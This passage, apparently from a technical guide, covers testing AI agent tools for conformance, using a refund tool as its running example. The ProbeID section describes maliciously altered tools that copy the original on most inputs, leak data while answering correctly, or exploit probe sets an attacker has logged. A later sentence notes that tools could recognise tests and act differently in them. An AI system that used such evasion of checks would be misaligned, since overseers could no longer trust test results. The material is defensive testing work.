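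The altered versions of the other two tools passed every time, however many probes the system used. One tool calculates the determinant of a matrix that the caller has stored under a name. The generated probes used names with no stored matrix, so the original and altered versions both reported that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts several units in one call. The generator produced only seven distinct probes for it, and none used an altered conversion. These tools needed better probes, including calls that first create the data.

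An agent working on 16 tasks without ProbeID received wrong values from the altered servers in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could check, affecting 15 tasks. With all the stored probes in use, it received wrong values in 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting nine tasks. All 20 came from the same two tools that the probes had missed. The benchmark scored every task as a success in every run, so its success rate did not reflect the wrong values.

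The comparison can also miss rare changes and changes to noisy tools. In a second study, Chen and colleagues altered the responses of 22 local tools on about one input in 20. The altered versions of 14 tools passed even with 512 probes. For the noisiest weather tool, the usual variation plus the allowance exceeded 1, the highest possible score, so a version in which every response was wrong still passed. A stricter statistical rule, which the researchers added after seeing these results, caught both kinds of change. It also rejected every legitimate update they tried that altered the responses, so someone would have to review and approve each of those again.

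### State, secrecy and unseen effects

Chen and colleagues tested a stateful tool separately. The original adds 1 to a running total on each call, and the altered version adds 2. When the probes used a server that was already running, the total had changed since the reference run, so even the original no longer matched its own record, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each run started on a fresh server, ProbeID picked the original in all 30. A tester of refund_charge therefore needs the same resets as the earlier tests, and should compare whole sequences of calls.

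Choosing probes at random keeps an attacker from predicting them, which matters only if someone has altered the tool deliberately. Suppose the altered tool copies the original on a fraction ρ of inputs. All m random probes fall within that fraction with probability ρᵐ, which is 18.5% for ρ = 0.9 and m = 16. In a live test with similar values, ProbeID identified the original in 84.4% of trials with random probes, but in none when the attacker knew a fixed set of probes. In the agent study, the system sent every stored probe each time, so an attacker who logged the calls could learn them all.

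ProbeID normally checks only responses, so a tool that returns the right responses while leaking data will pass. The state score can catch some of these leaks. If the harness stores the recorded changes and contacts with each probe, a new connection to an analytics company counts as a difference.

### When to rerun the tests

A fixed version number does not guarantee fixed behaviour. Chen and colleagues stored probes for 59 read-only tools on 16 published servers, and sent the same calls again 11 times over 11 weeks without changing any server's version. Seven tools changed by more than their usual variation:

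| Tools | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | New readings and forecasts | Normal updates to the data |
| One tool that recommends Amazon documentation | Average score rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days | Not identified; the tool relies on an outside service |
| Three tools on two servers | Different wording in error messages | A reinstallation at the same server versions |

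The third change happened because the servers accept any version of a validation library within a range that spans two major releases. The researchers had not recorded which version was installed at the start. A tester should save the full list of installed libraries with the test results.

None of the seven changes was evidence of malice. The researchers applied exact comparison with up to 32 probes to the final run, and it flagged only three of the changes. Three of the four it missed had just one stored probe.

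*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the entries of 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. These entries include a description of up to 100 characters. The study did not observe the servers' tools or the longer tool descriptions that models read.

| Days | Entry changed | Description changed | Prediction for the entry from the daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
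| 30 | 11.9% | 3.3% | 35.8% |
| 60 | 16.3% | 5.5% | 58.7% |
| 89 | 19.1% | 6.9% | 73.1% |

The last column assumes that 1.465% of servers change each day and that each change affects a new server, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8% after 30 days. But the same servers change repeatedly. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes, and about three-quarters never changed. The 89-day figures are the least certain because they rely on overlapping groups from the registry's early months.

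Bharti found that, with capacity to recheck 5% of servers, prioritizing those that had changed most often would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by, and about half of all servers whose descriptions changed were new arrivals with no history. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and rechecking every server at regular intervals.

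For a tool, a changed hash is a good reason to rerun the tests, but the Amazon documentation tool changed its responses without any visible update. The tester should rerun them when any of these happens:

- The tool's description, schema or annotations change.
- Someone updates or reinstalls the tool or one of its libraries.
- A service that the tool relies on announces a change.
- A set number of days has passed.

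The best interval depends on costs. Suppose a test run costs c, harmful changes occur at a rate of h per day, and each day with an undetected change costs L. If the shop tests every C days and each run detects any change, a change goes unnoticed for C/2 days on average. As long as changes are rare, the cost per day is about

c/C + hLC/2

which is lowest when C = √(2c/(hL)). If a run costs 1 dollar, a harmful change happens once in 1,000 days, and an undetected change costs 200 dollars a day, the shop should test about every three days. Neither study measured the rate of harmful changes, so the shop has to assume a value for h.

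Tests that miss some changes need to run more often. If runs are C apart and each detects a change with probability q, independently of earlier runs, the average delay before detection is C(1/q − 1/2). At q = 0.5 the delay is three times as long as with perfect detection, and the best interval in this example falls to about 1.8 days. Runs that repeat a fixed set of probes are not independent, so each run should include new ones. For the determinant tool q was 0, so running the tests more often would not have helped.

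### Measuring how faithful a replica is

Mazhar and colleagues found 94 operations in which an emulator differed from the real service, including 37 that the emulator's maker listed as fully supported. Developers often treat an emulator as equivalent to the real service, especially for operations listed this way. The share of operations with differences varied widely, from one of 15 in Microsoft's table service to 27 of 53 in Amazon's DynamoDB database, largely because the DynamoDB emulator lacked many of the database's operations.

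They then ran the tests of ten software projects on both the emulators and the real services. In five of the projects, a total of 100 tests gave different results on the two. Of these, 96 passed on the emulator but failed on the real service, and the other four were false alarms, which failed only on the emulator. One project, DurableTask, accounted for 79 of the 96, but in the other four projects tests that passed only on the emulator still outnumbered false alarms by 17 to four.

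Timing explains one of the DurableTask failures. The test deletes a container and immediately creates another with the same name. The emulator finishes the deletion before it replies, but the real service deletes in the background and rejects the new container until the deletion is finished.

A general fidelity score would have been a poor guide for these projects. IdentityAzureTable used none of the operations with known differences, while every DurableTask test used at least one. A tester should therefore measure agreement on the calls that the tool makes, and report it separately for each kind of call. If a copy of the payment processor matches the real one in all 400 immediate repeats but in neither of the two late repeats, the overall agreement is 99.5%, but the copy is useless for testing late repeats.

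Mazhar and colleagues built a program called ET to decide which tests, after running on an emulator, should run again on the real service. One of its policies keeps a list of call sequences, with their arguments and responses, that have already matched between the emulator and the real service. A test runs again only if its sequence is not on the list. Together, this policy and a list of operations known to differ avoided between 0% and 100% of the calls to the real service, depending on the project. Using the real service can be cheap anyway. One project's 189 tests made about 120,000 calls, and running them 500 times cost $74.50, or about 15 cents a run.

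A service's owner can go further. *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)* (Jaber, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes reference models for the interface of Amazon's S3 storage service. These models cover the behaviour customers see, whereas the ShardStore models discussed earlier cover a storage component inside S3. Jaber and colleagues group requests and states into abstract classes and check them systematically, and the resulting models are accurate enough to serve as de facto specifications. Amazon continuously compares the models with S3 as the service changes.

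The same idea works on a small scale for refund_charge. A key can be unused, in progress, completed or expired, and an amount can be too low, within the balance or above it. That gives 12 combinations to compare on the real processor and its copy. Listing the classes makes the tester consider whether keys expire, although any class nobody thinks of will still be missing.

Anyone who compares a tool with a replica built by someone else should also find out what the builders left out before relying on a passing result. Pysklo and colleagues' replicas, for example, omit analytics.

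### When both programs make the same mistake

Two programs can agree and both be wrong, even if different people wrote them. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from one specification, and ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

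This happens because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen developer's program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Independent failures would give only the first term, so the two agree only if every input is equally hard.

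Suppose 1% of refunds are in yen, 30% of developers mistakenly multiply yen amounts by 100, and they make no other mistakes. The average failure rate is 0.3%, so if programs failed independently, two would fail together on nine refunds in a million. The actual figure is 900 in a million. If refund_charge contains the mistake, there is a 30% chance that the second program does too, in which case no number of comparisons will reveal it.

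Two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one, so adding a third program and taking a majority vote does not solve this. Reducing what the programs share helps more. Whoever writes the copy should work from the processor's documentation and observed behaviour, without reading refund_charge's code. If a language model wrote both programs from the same documentation, it may well have misread the same sentence both times. The processor's test account is the best check on such a mistake, because its behaviour does not depend on how anyone read the documentation.

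### A key that expires after 24 hours

Suppose the shop has fixed the in-flight defect in refund_charge by using the pending refund record described earlier, and the tool resends any pending request under the same key after a crash. The processor claims each key before paying, so a repeated request cannot cause a second payment while the processor still has the key stored.

The real processor forgets keys after 24 hours. The shop's copy of it keeps them for ever, because its developer stored them in a table and never wrote any code to delete them. The shop runs three comparisons:

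- **Old and new versions of the tool, both on the copy:** all results match in ordinary use.
- **The new version on the copy, and the state model:** all results match, even after crashes and with the clock moved forward by 30 days. The copy contains no expiry rule for the clock to trigger.
- **The new version on the copy and on the processor's test account:** all results match, because every sequence finishes within minutes and the harness masks key_expires_at.

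Then the processor pays a refund of 20 dollars on a charge of 50 under the key k1. The shop's server crashes before it can complete the refund record. When it restarts, it resends the request. The total that the customer receives depends on how long the server was down:

| Time before the request is resent | Total paid by the copy | Total paid by the real processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 dollars | 20 dollars |
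| 23 hours | 20 dollars | 20 dollars |
| 25 hours | 20 dollars | 40 dollars |

An agent can safely repeat a completed refund because the tool finds the key in its own record. Repeating a refund is dangerous only while the refund is still pending, so the problem is easy to miss.

The shop needs one slow test on the processor's test account: create a charge of 2 dollars, refund 1 dollar under a key, wait 25 hours, and send the same request directly to the processor again. A nightly run can start one such test and finish an earlier one. Once the test has shown that the processor pays twice, the developer adds a 24-hour limit to the copy. The harness can then move the copy's clock and run a new check in seconds:

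| No. | Situation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The server crashes after the payment and restarts more than 24 hours later | One refund record; b′ = b − a; m′ = m + a; a repeat returns the confirmation of that refund |

To pass, refund_charge has to stop blindly resending a request once it has been pending for, say, 23 hours. The tool should then wait until the processor's declared limit on in-flight time has passed since the last attempt, and look up the refund in the processor's records. If the refund exists, the tool completes its own record. If not, it can send the request again. Each request should carry the ID of the shop's refund record, so that the lookup does not return another refund of the same amount.

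The slow test should keep running after the repair, because the processor could shorten the 24-hour period at any time and the copy would not change with it.

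## How much assurance passing tests give

Suppose that refund_charge, after all the repairs so far, passes every check on every call the shop generates. From this run of passes, we can easily calculate an upper limit on how often the tool violates its declaration. But the calculation relies on four assumptions, and agent tools tend to break all of them.

### The bound from n passes

Let p be the probability that a call violates the declaration. If calls are independent, n calls in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can rule out every value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

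(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so, with 95% confidence,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

| Passed calls | Highest violation rate | Violations in a million calls at that rate | Test time at 5 seconds a call |
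|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 8 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 42 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 174 days |

The first row uses Hypothesis's default number of test cases. A shop that makes 1,000 refunds a day could pass 3,000 tests and still make one bad refund a day.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If a tool's true violation rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of runs of 3,000 calls would pass every test. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular tool's rate is below 0.1%, because that probability would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand. Lower rates often go undetected, and a tool with 200 violations per million calls would pass all 3,000 tests 55% of the time.

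If a call fails and the developer repairs the tool, the count of passing calls goes back to zero, because the repair may have added a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

### How agent tools break the assumptions

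Suppose the 3,000 calls come from 150 sequences of 20, and each sequence uses a single charge. A mistake in setting up the charge can affect all 20 results, so the tester should count 150 independent tests, which makes the bound 2% per sequence.

Dependence can do more than weaken the bound. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that additional passes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. In a simplified version of their example, an assessor wants to know whether the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 and starts with these beliefs:

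- 75% that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and calls are independent.
- 20% that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and calls are independent.
- 5% that the rate is 1 in 10,000 but every call in a test run has the same outcome as the first, so a run that starts well reveals nothing more.

| Passed calls | Confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | Less than 0.1% |

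At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a million calls should produce about ten failures. Seeing none suggests that the tests can't reveal the failures, perhaps because they are too easy or the oracle is faulty. The fall in confidence depends on the assessor assigning zero probability to the tool being fault-free. If the assessor is instead 75% confident that the tool is perfect, confidence rises and levels off near 94%.

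The test calls have to come from the **operational profile**, which is the distribution of calls and states in real use. For an agent tool, this profile depends on the model that makes the calls. If the shop switches to a model that retries more readily, repeated refunds become more common and the old bound no longer applies, even though refund_charge hasn't changed.

A good generator also departs from the profile deliberately, for example by giving each currency a fixed share of the cases. The tester can correct for this. Suppose that class i makes up a share wᵢ of real calls, and that all nᵢ tests of that class pass. With 95% confidence, the overall violation rate is at most about three times the largest wᵢ/nᵢ. In the following example, one real charge in 500 is in yen, the others are in dollars, and the tester runs 3,000 calls:

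| | Tests match real use | A fifth of tests in yen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed yen tests | 6 | 600 |
| Bound for yen calls | 39% | 0.5% |
| Bound for all calls | 0.1% | 0.125% |

The extra yen tests barely weaken the overall bound and greatly improve the bound for yen. The shop can get the shares from its sales records, but a tester of a public server may not know them.

The bound of 3/n assumes that the checks detect every violation. If they detect only a fraction q, the bound becomes 3/(qn). For example, if the harness misses half of the forbidden contacts because it stops recording too early, the tester needs twice as many passes for the same bound. If the harness doesn't record network traffic, q is 0 for those contacts and no number of passes gives a bound.

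In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the harness and the oracle now limit confidence more than before.

The bound applies only to the tool as tested, and a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same.

Finally, if a tool can recognise tests and behave differently in them, its passes support no inference about real use.

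### Rare triggers and unreachable ones

Suppose a fault appears only after four particular operations in a row. The harness chooses each operation at random from ten and runs sequences of 20 steps. The four operations can start at any of 17 positions, and each position has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so about 0.17% of sequences trigger the fault. The probability that 1,000 sequences find it is

1 − (1 − 0.0017)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

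If the fault also needs one argument value out of 1,000, the chance per sequence falls to 0.00017%, and 1,000 sequences have only about a 0.17% chance of finding it. The tester would need about 1.8 million sequences for a 95% chance.

Both faults are rare but reachable, and a better generator improves the chance of finding them far more than extra runs do. If the code treats one value specially and the generator chooses that value a tenth of the time, 1,000 sequences have about a 16% chance of finding the second fault, almost a hundred times the original chance. The tester can also cover the sequences systematically. There are 10,000 ways to choose four operations in order, and a de Bruijn sequence contains each of them exactly once in 10,003 steps. The random test used 20,000 steps and still had an 18% chance of missing the fault. However, the systematic sequence works only if every operation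 is possible at every point and the earlier steps do not prevent the fault.

If the harness never advances the clock, it has zero probability of triggering a fault that needs the clock to advance by a day, however many sequences it runs, as with the expired key in refund_charge. The calculated bound still shrinks with each pass, although the tests provide no information about this fault.

The tester should therefore list the conditions that the harness holds fixed. For refund_charge, these might include the date, the number of refunds on a charge, the size of the database, the caller's access rights and the version of the processor's interface. If any of these conditions varies in real use, the tester should either change the harness to vary it or state that the result does not cover that variation.

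### The limits of failure-free testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish the failure rates required of aircraft and other life-critical systems. Their example is a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which means it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take on average 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

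Repairing the software during testing does not make the plan practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from experiments on six programs in which each repair lowered the failure rate by a predictable factor. They estimated that finding only the last fault that needed to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which a probability represents an observer's degree of belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

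t₀/(t₀ + t)

The result is nearly the same for calls. After 3,000 calls pass, the next 3,000 have about a 50% chance of all passing, and the next million have about a 0.3% chance.

Littlewood and Strigini also explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Developers find and remove the faults that often cause failures first, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. In one set of test data, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

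These results are less discouraging for agent tools than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a test takes 0.1 seconds, a system with ten inputs a second needs the 1.14 million years of testing given above, but a system with one input a month needs only 16 days. They set this exception aside because real-time systems seldom qualify, but many agent tools do.

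If the shop makes 1,000 refunds a day and wants an expected rate of no more than one violation a year, it needs about 1.1 million passes. At five seconds a call, this takes 63 days in one test environment or less than a day in 100. With a local copy of the processor that answers in 0.1 seconds, it takes about 30 hours. That many tests is then manageable, and the result depends on whether the copy, the generator and the oracle are good enough.

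In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits on what testing can establish, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, that other writers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They also report that engineers still disagree about using failure probabilities for design faults. Some consider them a dangerous temptation to self-delusion, and others use the difficulty of proving very low rates to justify certification without any numbers. Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities because doing so makes a lack of evidence visible. That is a good reason to use them for agent tools too, as long as the assumptions appear next to the number.

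### Adding prior evidence

A tester usually knows something about a tool before the first call. The developer may have reviewed the code, or a simpler version may have run for years. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the test results, but they require a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each violation rate was before testing.

Few people can justify a complete prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the assessor only for the probability that the rate lies in each of a few ranges. Their method then finds the least favourable prior that fits those answers. Suppose the assessor is θ sure that the rate is at most y. After k passes, the worst-case probability that the next m calls all pass is the smallest value, over all rates x above y, of

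[θ(1 − y)^(k+m) + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [θ(1 − y)^k + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^k]

The least favourable failure rate, x, is an intermediate one, because a high rate would probably have shown up in the tests and a very low one would cause little trouble later. After 3,000 passes, with m = 10,000 and the prior in the table below, the least favourable x is about 1 in 6,500.

| Passed calls | Next 10,000 all pass, no prior opinion | Next 10,000 all pass, 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in a million |
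|---|---|---|
| 0 | No useful answer | 89% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 94% |
| 30,000 | 75% | 98% |

Most of the 94% comes from the prior, so the assessor has to justify the prior. A provider's record is weaker support for it than it looks. If an assessor starts with no opinion and sees n out of n earlier products succeed, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight conforming tools from the same provider, the probability that the ninth conforms is therefore 90%, provided it is similar to the others.

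Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that different priors meant to represent ignorance can give conflicting advice. After 3,000 passes, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected violation rate of 0.033%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.017%. They also object to using cautious 95% bounds in later decisions. A shop that estimated its losses from the 0.1% bound would expect about three times as many violations as the first prior implies and six times as many as the second, and might reject a tool that is better than the alternative. The bound is suitable for setting a safety limit, but the shop should use the whole distribution to compare costs.

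### Estimating behaviour not yet seen

The rule of three uses only the number of passes, while Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) also uses what the calls did. It treats testing as ecologists treat the discovery of species. If a sample contains many species seen only once, there are probably more to find. In testing, a species can be a branch of the code, a path through it or a fault. *STADS* grew out of fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs.

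Suppose each call belongs to exactly one class of behaviour, and f₁ classes have appeared exactly once in n calls. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next call shows a new class is

f₁/n

If six classes of behaviour appear exactly once each in 3,000 calls to refund_charge, the estimated chance that the next call shows a new class is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. A tester without the code can define the classes by the kind of response and the locations that changed. The estimate helps a tester decide when to stop, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate it to a longer run.

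A real call runs many branches at once, which distorts the estimate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the first call runs 23 branches, so the estimated "probability" is 23. They count the calls that contain at least one branch seen only once, instead of the branches themselves, so their estimate can never exceed 1. In the same example, the 100th call enters a long, rarely used part of the program and raises the old estimate to 10.21, while the new one is 0.03. On eight real programs, the new method's median error was a fifth of the old one's.

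A fault can occur without new behaviour, which is a problem for conformance testing. The version of refund_charge that multiplies every amount by 100 runs the same line for dollars and yen, so code coverage can be complete and the estimate close to zero before the tester has made a single yen refund. In Lee and Böhme's theory, the faults themselves are classes, but until a fault appears, the estimate comes only from branches. The tester can reduce the problem by including the currency and the state of the key in the definition of a class.

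The method also needs a fixed distribution of inputs. A generator that learns from its results, such as ToFu's, favours inputs that reached new code, so its later calls come from a different distribution than its earlier ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. A related problem, estimating how much code a fuzzer can ever reach, remains open. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that existing estimates tend to be too low. They plan to test a proposed remedy of delaying the estimate until as many branches have appeared once as have appeared twice. Its proof applies only when all branches are equally likely.

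*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies f₁/n to users instead of generated inputs. Each class is a defect, and each observation is a user who encountered one. This method needs no separate operational profile, but it requires automatic records of every encounter, because people often report a defect only once even when many of them encounter it.

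Their estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it fell below the true value in 47% of samples. It is also zero whenever no defect has appeared exactly once, including when a test suite has found no defects. A shop whose tests all passed should therefore use the rule of three, and keep this method for violations it records in production.

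### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing replaces random choice with a guarantee that certain combinations occur. The tester lists the factors that might matter and a few values for each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Currency | Dollar, euro, yen, dinar |
| Key | Unused, in progress, completed, expired |
| Amount | Too low, within the balance, above it |
| Processor | Accepts, refuses, times out |
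| Delivery | Once, twice |
| Server | Keeps running, restarts |

There are 576 combinations of values. Because there are 16 pairs of currency and key, a suite that contains every pair of values needs at least 16 tests, and usually only a few more. Covering every group of three values takes at least 48 tests.

The evidence for this method comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2004, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo published an analysis of failures in several kinds of software, including medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed more than six. The analysis covered only failures that people had noticed and recorded, so it may underrepresent faults that need many conditions.

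Passing the suite gives certainty only about the combinations of values it lists, and doesn't estimate how often the tool fails in use. If the list omits a value, such as an expired key, no test covers it. A test can also be wasted if the tool rejects the call early. For example, refund_charge returns an error when the amount is too low, before it uses the currency or the processor. The tester should therefore test invalid values separately and count a pair of values as covered only if the call reached the code that uses it. Finding faults that depend on the order of calls also requires testing sequences of calls.

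### Complete test suites

Some test suites are complete in a strict sense: every faulty tool fails at least one test, provided that the stated assumptions hold. The classic example is the W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978. The specification is a finite-state machine, a model with a limited number of states in which each input produces an output and leads to a next state. The method builds each test from three parts:

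1. A sequence that reaches a state and then takes one of its transitions.
2. Every possible sequence of extra inputs up to length m − n, where n is the number of states in the specification and m is the most the tool could have.
3. A sequence that tells the resulting state apart from the others.

The second part exposes hidden states. Suppose a model of one idempotency key has three states, unused, pending and completed, and five kinds of input. The first part gives 16 sequences and the third needs at most two, so the number of tests grows as follows:

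| Extra states in the tool | Tests at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 192 |
| 2 | 992 |
| 5 | 124,992 |

Within the bound, the suite is certain to find even rare faults, which no random test can guarantee. But the bound on m is an assumption about code that the tester can't see. For example, a counter that locks an account at the fifth call adds several states. The method also needs a reliable reset, a tool that responds the same way each time, and a complete list of relevant inputs. If no input advances the clock, the guarantee doesn't cover behavior that depends on time passing.

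Jan Tretmans developed a more flexible theory in the 1990s, called ioco, for input-output conformance. It allows a specification to permit several outputs and to leave some inputs open. A tool i conforms to a specification s if

out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

for every sequence σ of inputs and outputs that s describes. Here, out(i after σ) is the set of outputs that the tool can produce after that sequence. Silence counts as an output, so a tool that never answers fails unless the specification allows it to stay silent. For use with conformance as defined earlier, the tester has to treat recorded effects as outputs too. Otherwise, the theory compares only responses.

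Tests generated by Tretmans's method never fail a conforming tool, and the full set of them catches every nonconforming one. For most specifications that set is infinite, so testers can run only some of the tests. If the tool can respond in several ways, the tester must also assume that repeated runs will eventually show all of them.

For refund_charge, a complete suite is practical for the life of a single key, where the states are few and mistakes are expensive. Random sequences are better for testing interactions among many charges and keys.

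### Seeding known defects

A tester can measure which defects a test suite detects by planting some in a copy of the tool and running the tests. This is called mutation analysis when a program makes the changes, for example by replacing a plus with a minus. For a remote tool, the tester can use a program between the harness and the server to alter responses, or plant the defects in a replica.

The best defects to plant are those that would survive a specific weakness in the harness:

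| Defect in refund_charge | Survives if the harness |
|---|---|
| Contacts an analytics company | Records no network traffic |
| Multiplies every amount by 100 | Generates only dollar charges |
| Looks for the key only in the latest refund | Resets the state before every call |
| Saves the key only after paying | Never overlaps two calls |
| Lowers the balance even if the processor refuses | Never causes a refusal by the processor |
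| Pays again when a key has expired | Cannot move the clock |

Seeding defects also addresses Salako and Zhao's concern about tests that cannot fail. They found that a few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident than an unbroken run of passes, because the failures show that outcomes vary. Testers can get similar evidence about the oracle by planting a defect instead of waiting for a real one.

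*Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of undetected mutants (the altered copies) is the best available measure of the defects that testing misses. It cites evidence that mutants resemble real faults and that test suites that detect more mutants leave fewer bugs to be found later. But the paper calls this measure ordinal, meaning that it can rank test suites but can't show how many faults remain.

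Planted defects can be used to estimate roughly how many real faults remain. If the suite catches 16 of 20 planted defects, its detection rate is about 80%. If it has also found eight real faults, there were probably about ten, so about two remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Developers tend to plant mistakes they can imagine and have already written checks for, so the detection rate for real faults is likely to be lower. Twenty defects is also a small sample. Even a suite that catches all 20 could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 14% of defects of the same kind.

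A tester can check the generator by planting defects with known triggers. The fault that needs four operations in a row should appear in about 82% of runs of 1,000 sequences. If it appears in only 10%, the generator is probably discarding or avoiding some of the sequences the tester thought it was producing.

### What a test report should state

A statement that a tool "passed 3,000 tests" omits nearly everything a reader needs to judge the result. A report on refund_charge could contain the following:

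| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What was tested | Version 15, the hash of its description and schema, all library versions, and the dates |
| Declaration | The 14 checks, and the request log and update time as ignored locations |
| Observation | Snapshots, network capture and the processor's records; 10 seconds of waiting; one control run per call |
| Calls | 3,000 separate calls, 20% in yen; 2,400 refunds and 600 expected refusals |
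| Sequences | 1,000 independent sequences of 20 steps |
| Result | No violations; at most 0.125% of calls and 0.3% of sequences at 95% confidence, weighted by last year's sales |
| Assumptions | Agents call the tool as they did last year; the oracle detects every violation |
| Replicas | Crash tests on the shop's copy of the processor; expired keys also on the real test account |
| Never varied | One server, one access level, no more than 20 refunds on a charge |
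| Seeded defects | 18 of 20 caught; both misses involved contacts more than 10 seconds after the call |
| Earlier failures | Two, with the seeds that reproduce them; all counts restarted after the last repair |

The two missed defects contradict the assumption that the oracle is perfect. The tester should either lengthen the wait or exclude late contacts from the bound. The report should also give separate results for rare but expensive classes of call, since an overall rate can hide a class in which every call fails. Readers who plan to use the tool with a different model or currency can then see which parts of the result still apply.

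### Risks that need run-time limits

Testing is a poor way to control a risk if a single violation would do too much harm, if the harness cannot create the conditions that trigger it, or if the tool may change without notice. For these risks, the shop needs a limit that works during real calls, whatever the tool's code does. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems that do not depend on extremely reliable software. As an example, they cite guidance for the British nuclear industry against assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. This guidance leads to separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

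For refund_charge, the limits could be:

- **A cap on payouts:** the processor refuses refunds above a set daily total, so an unknown fault can cost no more than that total in a day.
- **A network rule:** the server can connect only to the processor, which blocks a forbidden contact on the first attempt.
- **A change check:** the client stops using the tool if its description or schema changes, until the tests have passed again.
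- **A daily comparison:** a separate program compares the shop's refund records with the processor's and reports any difference.

A cap has to apply to the amount the tool sends to the processor. If it applied to the amount in the agent's request, a request for 317 yen would pass even though the tool sends 31,700.

The failure rates of the tool and the limit can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. If each fails in one case in 1,000, they would then fail together in one case in a million. But a tool and a limit that share a faulty currency table fail on the same yen refunds. Butler and Finelli show that such a connection is hard to detect. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independent programs would. A test of 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. The shop should therefore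 keep the limits simple, build them from different code and data than the tool uses, and test each one by deliberately exceeding it.

Limits also cannot make a tool do what it failed to do. If refund_charge returns a confirmation without paying the customer, the cap and the network rule have nothing to block. Only the daily comparison can reveal the missing refund, and a person or another program then has to issue it.
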